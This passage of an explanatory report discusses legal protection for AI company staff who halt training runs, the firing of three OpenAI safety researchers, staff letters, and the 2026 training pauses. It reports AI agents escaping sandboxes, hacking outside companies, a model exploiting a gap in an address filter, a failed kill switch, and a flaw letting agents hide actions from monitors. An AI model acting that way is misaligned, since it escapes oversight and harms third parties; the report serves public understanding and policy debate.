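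An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Employees would have six years to bring a claim, compared with 30 days under section 11(c), according to The Legal 500.

The bill was still pending on November 5, 2026. In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. He chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee has jurisdiction over the bill, according to the Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

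Broader legislation in the House could also affect California's law. A draft released in June would have created whistleblower protections and blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Its sponsors then split it into separate bills. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that one of them would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, and that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. The final wording would determine whether SB 53's employee protections survived. If they did not, AI staff in California could lose the only protection written for them, unless Congress had passed a replacement.

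### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's general whistleblower directive dates from 2019 and has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. If an employer dismisses someone who made a report, it has to prove that it had a different and justified reason.

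The directive can also protect a person who goes to the press, for example if there is an imminent danger to the public. SB 53 lists only government bodies and people inside the company as recipients of protected reports.

However, the person must report a breach of the law, not just a danger. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. An employee who reported the danger of testing a purely internal model, like the main one in the Hugging Face break-in, might therefore not have been reporting a breach.

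New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws too, but an employee there would probably get more help from the state's general whistleblower law. New York's law protects people who refuse to take part in an activity, or report it, if they reasonably believe that it breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Illinois protects refusal when the employee believes in good faith that taking part would be illegal. California's general law protects refusal only when the activity would actually break the law.

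| Law | Who it covers | Protected act | What the employee must reasonably believe | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Staff who assess, manage or address critical safety risks | Reporting to government or inside the company | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Court order and lawyers' fees |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Employees, former employees and contractors | Reporting | A security vulnerability, a breach of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial danger | Job back and double back pay |
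| EU directive | Employees, former employees, contractors and applicants | Reporting and, in some cases, going public | A breach of the AI Act | Set by each country |
| New York's general law | Employees, former employees and contractors | Reporting or refusing to take part | A breach of law or a danger to public health or safety | Job back and back pay |

None of the four lists halting other people's work as a protected act.

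### An engineer ends a run

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains the computers for a large training run. At 2 a.m. she sees the run sending data to an address she doesn't recognize. Nobody answers her page, so she stops the run and writes to her manager that a model may have escaped. The company loses $500,000 of computing time. The traffic turns out to be from a backup that a colleague misconfigured, and the company dismisses her for exceeding her authority.

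Under SB 53, her message to the manager might count as a protected report, and her claim would not fail just because the alarm was false. But she would have to show that she was a covered employee, which could be hard because her job was to maintain the computers. She would also need reasonable cause to believe that the traffic pointed to a catastrophe, and one unfamiliar address is weak evidence of that.

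Even if she succeeded on both points, the company would argue that it dismissed her for ending the run, not for writing the message. The company would bear the burden of proof, but it could point to a $500,000 loss and a decision she had no authority to make. It would not have this defense if she had sent the same message without ending the run. The law therefore gives her a reason to report the danger and let the run continue, which is the wrong choice if a model really has escaped.

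California's general law on refusing illegal work wouldn't help her, because nothing illegal was happening. The federal rule on refusing dangerous work wouldn't help either, because she was in no physical danger.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would remove the question about her job if Congress passed it. She could also argue that the unanswered page was a failure to respond to a danger. The company would still say it dismissed her for the halt.

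If she had worked in Dublin, the company would have had to justify the dismissal once she showed that she had made a protected report. But for the report to be protected, she would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the run breached the AI Act, and it is doubtful that she would have had them while the model was still in training.

In New York she could have refused to keep working on the run if she reasonably believed it endangered the public. Her refusal would have covered only her own work, and the run would probably have continued without her. A court would have to interpret refusing to take part quite broadly to include shutting down a job that belonged to her colleagues.

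A law would have to cover people who end a run in good faith, even when nobody finds a hazard afterwards, to protect her. The Delaware City refinery's union contract gives roughly this protection to workers who stop a job. A legislature might reasonably limit the protection to short pauses, or to runs that can continue from a saved copy, because an unlimited right would also protect an employee who kept stopping work over groundless fears.

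### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three researchers, none of whom had halted a run. The case is about what AI staff may tell outsiders, which SB 53 barely addresses.

The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni was trying to persuade companies not to adopt AI designs that would hide a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. Both had helped lead a 2025 paper arguing that companies should keep that reasoning visible. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

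OpenAI first said that the three researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. On October 9, after the three had published a letter about their dismissal, the company attributed the firings to a "breach of trust" and denied that they had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not say what information was involved.

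The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He added that "talking to METR was my job," in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

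*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account. On September 1 the technology site The Information published a story about the design of Astra, OpenAI's newest model. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was the source, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

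Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are a normal security precaution in Silicon Valley. The deleted messages can't show whether anyone leaked a secret.

Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

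Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the reasons were probably a pretext because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though the meetings were simultaneous. That is a fair ground for suspicion, but the leak inquiry gave OpenAI a motive unrelated to the researchers' views on safety, and the company had tolerated public criticism before. Three weeks earlier, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and happy to be allowed to say so. The reporting establishes that there was an inquiry and how OpenAI carried it out, but not whether any secret left the company through these three people.

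If the OpenAI employees sued under SB 53, their warnings inside the company would help them more than their conversations with outsiders. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, which may count as a protected report if he was a covered employee and believed that a catastrophic risk was involved. SB 53 does not list Greenblatt or METR as recipients of protected reports. OpenAI could therefore argue that it punished the employees only for unprotected conversations, even if those conversations were only about safety.

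No news outlet seems to have reported a lawsuit or an official complaint by any of the three. In their letter of October 29, House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared and why it was grounds for dismissal, and requested answers by November 13. They also asked Sam Altman, the chief executive, to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Such a letter can't force a company to reply. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but the caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not its employment laws.

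### Contracts and company policies

AI companies can also discourage objections through the contracts staff sign. Confidentiality terms forbid employees to reveal company information, and non-disparagement terms forbid them to criticize the company, even if they reveal nothing. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement of this sort and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

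SB 53 now bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, and the federal bill would bar employers from having staff sign away the rights it gives them. Neither would let an employee discuss a danger with a journalist or an outside safety group if a confidentiality agreement prohibited it.

The remedies also cover less of an employee's loss when she has shares at stake. An engineer on $300,000 a year who took six months to find another job would receive $300,000 in double back pay under the federal bill. If she also stood to lose $2 million in shares, that would cover less than a sixth of her potential loss. Getting her job back might be worth more to her than the back pay, provided she also got the shares back.

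An employee may also struggle to prove why a company dismissed her. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak up can tell who is right.

Internal policies are quicker to change than laws. OpenAI and Anthropic already give staff ways to report breaches of their safety frameworks, but Korbak's dismissal exposed a gap in the rules on talking to outside investigators. He wants companies to state clearly how employees may deal with these investigators, and says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to do so.

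Anthropic went some way towards this in October, when it agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and systems. It told employees to share information with them, apart from certain categories such as the architecture of its models, so employees at least know which subjects to avoid. But a change in architecture can itself be dangerous, as Balesni argued about designs that hide a model's reasoning. An employee worried about such a change would still have to raise it inside the company or with the government.

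## Would AI company staff stop a run?

An engineer who can end a run but has little legal protection may well report her suspicion and let the run continue. Her choice will depend partly on whether she worries that a particular run is misbehaving, as when agents leave their test environment, or that AI development as a whole is moving too fast. AI company staff have said a lot publicly about the pace of development, but there is much less evidence of what they would do about a suspicious run.

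### Shares and the risk of dismissal

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that employees there must stay six months before they can keep any of their shares. Plans to sell shares to the public give staff more to lose. In early September, Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a listing as soon as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. OpenAI was reportedly aiming for a listing at more than $1 trillion, probably the following year.

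Owning shares can give staff more reason to stop a run. Suppose an engineer holds 0.001% of a company worth $1 trillion, so her shares are worth $10 million. As a shareholder, she would lose $5 from a false stop that wasted $500,000 of computing, but $100,000 if an escaped model cut the company's value by 1%.

The problem is the unvested shares she could lose with her job. Suppose half of her shares have not vested and there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Stopping the run gains her $10,000 on average, but dismissal would cost her $5 million. If the chance of dismissal after a false stop is above about 1 in 450, she does better financially by letting the run continue. She may accept a larger risk if she thinks people could get hurt. A company could remove most of this penalty by promising that anyone who stops a run in good faith will have their shares vest on schedule, even if they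 lose their job.

An employee deciding whether to stop a run cares about the disruption mainly because of how her manager will react. Executives with a shipping date to meet may not welcome even a short delay, as two OpenAI employees reportedly found when they objected to poor monitoring.

### Small probabilities and rival companies

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI do what its developers intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Nolan's account of the survey gives no time limit for that estimate.

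Someone can believe this and still have little reason to stop a particular run. If companies carried out 10,000 large runs over the decade and a 10% risk were spread evenly across them, each run would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the catastrophe. Multiplying that chance by the world's population gives an expected loss of about 80,000 lives per run. If that loss justified stopping one run, it would justify stopping all 10,000, so a responder can't use it to choose which one to stop. They need evidence about the specific run, and such evidence is often ambiguous.

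Many staff also believe a rival would carry on if their own company stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that development may soon need to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon told Axios that the fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive.

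This argument is much stronger against slowing a research program than against stopping a single run. The danger OpenAI's agents posed to Hugging Face did not depend on a competitor's progress, and if OpenAI's responders had ended the hacking test on June 27, the company would have lost perhaps a few days. Still, people who believe they are in a race may come to resent every delay, even one that doesn't affect the outcome.

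Executives at both companies also hope that more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe, according to Nolan. An employee who shares that hope may worry that halting a run would also delay safety research.

### Staying in order to help

Some employees think they can do more good by keeping their jobs. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, encouraged AI staff who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying", according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times.

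A careful responder who loses her job over a false alarm won't be there when a real one comes. If her replacement would be less careful, she has a reason to save her credibility for a stronger case. But she could use the same reasoning to let every doubtful run continue, since a more serious case might always come later. The argument is sound only if she decides in advance what would be serious enough to stop a run.

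### Reasons for more courage than on a rig

AI researchers have unusually good alternatives if they lose their jobs. Fortune (2024) reported pay packages as high as $10 million for experienced researchers and engineers, and argued that talented people will leave a company they consider dangerous. It gave the example of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for a similar job at Anthropic. Wiblin says companies are scared that their staff will see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people.

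Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that good researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are almost irreplaceable, so a company would be reluctant to dismiss dozens of them at once. That is plausible for a group that size, but a responder who stops a run may be acting alone, and may be a security or infrastructure engineer whom the company can replace more easily than a leading researcher. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, which shows that scarce skills don't guarantee anyone's job.

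Concern about AI is also common at these companies, and it isn't new. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that had found significant worries among staff. Marks wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, a junior responder might get more sympathy from her superiors than a contractor's employee would have got in the drill shack at Macondo. But senior people are usually the ones with deadlines, and worrying about AI in general doesn't ensure that they'll take a particular alert seriously.

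### Three letters

AI company staff showed their power most clearly in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned within days. The staff had a financial interest in his return, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares. They also acted together and in support of their boss, so the letter shows how much leverage they had but not whether they would use it to halt dangerous work.

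The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 was smaller and more critical of the companies. Its 13 signatories included current and former employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). They asked companies not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns, to support an anonymous way to warn regulators and the public, to allow open criticism, and to avoid contracts that restrict it. None of the four requests Engadget lists was for the power to stop work.

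Far more people signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down or pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause", according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

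The number of signatories rose quickly. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from the day of publication posted by akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134, and Willison later reported 1,324. The table uses early figures from *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, with headcounts from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
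| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

These shares are a poor measure of how many staff are worried. Some may never have seen the letter, and others may have agreed with it but disliked signing petitions. The headcounts presumably include many people who don't work on models, so the share among researchers may be higher. The blogger thinks the organizers focused on senior staff.

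Signing also didn't require much agreement. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

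Signing the letter also didn't take much courage, at least at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Yet 267 people, almost a quarter of the July 28 list, withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers rather than from their employer, but that is a high share for a request their leaders supported. Someone who stops a run acts alone and can't stay anonymous for long.

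### A resignation and its effects

Coxon signed the July letter and resigned about six weeks later. He had researched model training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post that drew more than 115 million views, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so some people will speak out even if it means losing shares. But he had been there only four months and still owned shares in OpenAI. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He resigned because of where he thought the industry was heading, fearing that Anthropic would have to cut corners later, rather than in response to a dangerous run.

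In his final appeal, Coxon asked researchers whether they wanted to "kick off a superintelligent RL [reinforcement learning] run" without rigorously understanding the model's mind, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Refusing to start a run is easier than stopping one, because a researcher can discuss it with colleagues beforehand and no computing time has been used. But the company can ask somebody else to start it.

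Resignations could make a halt less likely. Suppose three people see a doubtful alert and each has a 10% chance of being willing to stop the run. The chance that at least one is willing is 27%. If the boldest people leave and each responder's chance drops to 5%, the chance that at least one is willing falls to 14%.

A public resignation may also embolden colleagues who stay. Hubinger and Marks publicly supported some of Coxon's claims while keeping their jobs at Anthropic. Six people told the New York Times that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave a similar warning on September 14, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

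### Organizing those who stay

Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff the same week Coxon resigned. The group wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Astral Codex Ten reports that some organizers are interested in using labor law and trade union methods, without necessarily forming official unions.

The post suggests how organized staff might deal with the fear of rivals. If OpenAI's leaders wanted to build a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, its researchers could refuse and ask their counterparts at Anthropic to do the same. Neither company would then have to worry that the other was going ahead. An agreement between the two groups of staff would probably face less antitrust scrutiny than one between the companies, though the blogger concedes that the legality of this example may be borderline.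 Meta or a Chinese company could still build the model. Staff who strike over a danger unrelated to their working conditions would also lose their legal protection against dismissal.

The post plans for possible strikes and doesn't report an actual one. A strike would also be too slow to stop a run that goes wrong overnight. But a staff group could negotiate in advance for a rule protecting whoever ends such a run, similar to the rule in the Delaware City refinery's union contract. It could also find a lawyer for someone the company punishes. Psst, a nonprofit that the post recommends, already gives legal advice to tech workers who are thinking of resigning or whistleblowing.

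### What a survey could find out

AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six large AI developers. It covers the concerns they might raise, the barriers to speaking up and the channels available. AIWI has promised a report.

Anonymity should encourage frank answers, but it makes the sample harder to check because respondents needn't name their employer. AIWI plans to filter out impostors partly by asking simple questions that only insiders could answer. Respondents also choose whether to take part, so worried employees may respond more often than contented ones, and the filtering won't correct for that.

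Knowing why staff keep quiet would still be useful. A researcher could also estimate how often staff stop runs by asking on-call responders how many alerts in the past month might have justified a halt, and in how many of those cases they ended the run. AI companies could check the answers against their own logs.

### Halts that nobody hears about

The published accounts of these letters, resignations and staff groups include no case of someone halting a run against their company's wishes. OpenAI's responders stopped runs in July, but they had the company's support.

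The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no employee has stopped a run. An employee who ended a run over a false alarm would have little reason to publicize it, and confidentiality terms might forbid it. If the alarm was real, the company might thank the employee and keep the incident private. If each halt had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming public, there would be a 36% chance that outsiders had heard of none even after 20 halts.

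News of internal disputes can also take months to emerge. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, noted that no new whistleblowing or retaliation at OpenAI had become public since its summer report. The two OpenAI employees' objections about monitoring became public only after the Hugging Face break-in, months after they had raised them.

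Companies have even less reason to disclose cases where staff noticed something suspicious and let a run continue. OpenAI's June 27 decision is public because agents in the same kind of test later broke into another company. If the agents had stayed inside the sandbox, outsiders would probably never have heard about the alert or the advice to continue.

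## The AI training pauses of 2026 compared with stand-downs and moratoria

Company leaders ordered the halts at AI companies that became public in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training in the summer and announced another halt in the autumn. Both appear to have acted voluntarily, without a government order.

### Who stopped what

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
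|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in July or August | Break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be a critical hacking risk | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Work resumed under tighter controls |
| OpenAI, until August 28 | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | OpenAI restarted the run after setting new safety requirements |
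| Anthropic, several weeks in July and August | Its models' unauthorized actions in hacking tests | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Presumably other training | Training apparently resumed by the end of August |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Apparently its public products | OpenAI restarted after repairs |
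| Anthropic, November to at least January | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | Still in force in early December |

OpenAI's first step after the break-in was broader than the two-week pause. OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided job by job which ones could resume. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the largest run was partway through or had not yet begun when OpenAI put it on hold, because OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it.

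Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organizations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. One of its models also took unauthorized actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the response as a pause in training unreleased models. Anthropic's own post of August 31 describes a narrower pause, covering only the higher-risk environments in which models practice tasks.

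Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ on what triggered it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI's incident report links the pause to an escape on September 20, when a research model found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed.

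In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to security and monitoring, and that Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with progress by January.

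### Closures, stand-downs and moratoria

All five were single-operator halts, because each applied only to the company that called it. Anthropic's November delay fits the term only loosely, since it did not follow an incident.

Anthropic's halt of external cyber evaluations resembles a closure, since it stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong. The summer pauses in reinforcement learning were closer to moratoria within one company, because they covered a class of work, including runs that had caused no trouble, as CDC's 2014 ban on transfers covered laboratories with no known lapse. OpenAI's largest run faced a hold point, because it could not go ahead until the new requirements were in place.

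OpenAI's September pause was the closest to a stand-down. After a run of incidents, its leaders stopped most work with the company's strongest models and used the time to look for faults. But staff kept working, and were presumably busier than usual. They had teams of AI agents try to break out of the company's restricted environments, and some escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that other organizations use.

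These discoveries are better evidence that the pause was useful than an autumn with few incidents would have been. Incidents often become less frequent after an unusually bad period whatever leaders do, but OpenAI would still have had those flaws if nobody had looked for them. It could perhaps have run the same search without pausing, but the agents in training could then have exploited the flaws during the search.

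Anthropic has also adopted a recurring moratorium. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt.

### What outsiders could check

The companies decided what to stop, when to restart, and when the public found out. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on August 18, after the pause had ended. The September pause became public about five days after it began. OpenAI restarted training on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on the earlier announcement would have thought training was still suspended.

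OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that would be hard for anyone outside the company to check. By contrast, CDC's laboratories had to satisfy a working group whose chairman had no connection to the lapses, and the riskiest activities at Los Alamos needed a separate inspection. METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

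Anthropic's November delay is no easier to audit. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter from techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the share-offering prospectus it filed on October 26. A false statement there could expose the company to legal action, so the author believes that Anthropic did delay something. The prospectus therefore gives outsiders some assurance that the delay was real, but little assurance that the safeguards improved.

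Announcing a pause also doesn't prove that it hurt the company. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of Amodei's essay, though index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. Anthropic had released two new models three weeks earlier, while holding back others from general release until it could better detect misuse. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That is plausible for a company racing others, but the 11 days give only a rough idea of how large the effect was.

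Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions to slow down. Evaluators working inside a company could provide some of the verification. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are not giving these evaluators all the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets. But checking a pause requires less access than judging a model. If a company wrote down the pause's scope and restart conditions at the outset, an evaluator could use its computing records to check which jobs ran, without learning how the model works.

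### Similar incidents, separate halts

By September, four companies had admitted to similar incidents. Meta said in August that a misconfigured test had let its Muse model reach the internet, where it hacked another company. Google disclosed in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. According to KTVU, Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

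The incidents at the four companies are stronger evidence of a shared cause than Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had when he halted deepwater drilling after a single blowout. All four companies had tested their models' hacking skills in environments that were less isolated than they thought. OpenAI and Anthropic also identified their reinforcement learning environments, where a model can learn to pursue a reward by harmful means, as part of the problem.

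A halt at one company does little to reduce a danger that several share. If four companies each have an independent 5% chance of a serious incident in a given month, the chance of at least one incident is 18.5%. If one company stops, the chance falls to 14.3%, so more than three-quarters of the risk remains.

The case for stopping every company was weaker than it was after the Macondo blowout because the AI break-ins were less severe. They caused no known deaths, and each company could make its tests safer to reconnect without waiting for its competitors. Someone worried about a future catastrophe could reply that regulators made a similar judgment when they let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash, and a second crash followed.

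Competition gave companies another reason not to stop. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sees competition as a safeguard, because customers won't buy a dangerous product and a company that fails to fix its models will fall behind. This may be true of dangers to customers, but it is less convincing for the harm to Hugging Face, which came from a test of a model that OpenAI did not intend to sell.

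In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Like staff members' fear of rivals, this is a better argument against a long pause than against stopping a faulty test.

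Anthropic then delayed its next model in November without waiting for anyone else, which was more than its revised policy seems to have required. Outsiders can't rely on the company to do so again. A written commitment would at least give employees and investors something to hold it to, though the February change shows that a company can rewrite such a commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

### Whether antitrust law stood in the way

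Companies could avoid falling behind by stopping together, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act may forbid.

On September 12, Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Nine days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the companies had coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers.

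Officials were unsympathetic to the request. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the combination to keep out new ones. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

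Their suspicion has a precedent. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, a French report on the dispute.

Kanter is probably right about sharing details of software flaws, which a 2014 government policy statement already treats as unlikely to cause antitrust problems. He is less clearly right about an agreement on when to train or release a model, which the statement does not settle and antitrust specialists disagree about. David Lawrence, formerly policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects agreements to do so. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing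 down, when they could have proposed joint safety procedures and treated any delay as a side effect.

The Justice Department can tell companies in advance how it views a proposed arrangement, and the head of its antitrust division has offered to meet any AI company with a concern. That would reduce the risk of a government case but would not stop a customer from suing.

Fear of antitrust law is a good explanation for the lack of a joint agreement, but it does not explain why other companies did not pause their own work, which each could lawfully do alone.

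### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Alaga and Schuett (2023) had worked out a scheme for joint pauses in *Coordinated Pausing*, three years before the break-ins. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and the other developers, once notified, pause related work. They resume after they have analyzed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could take four forms:

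1. Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
2. Developers agree with one another to pause.
3. Developers use the same auditor and agree to pause if a model fails its tests.
4. The law requires developers to test their models and to pause if one fails.

The AI training pauses of summer 2026 most resembled voluntary halts, but they lacked the central step, in which other companies stop too. OpenAI and Anthropic paused after incidents involving their own models, and no matching training pause at Google or Meta seems to have become public.

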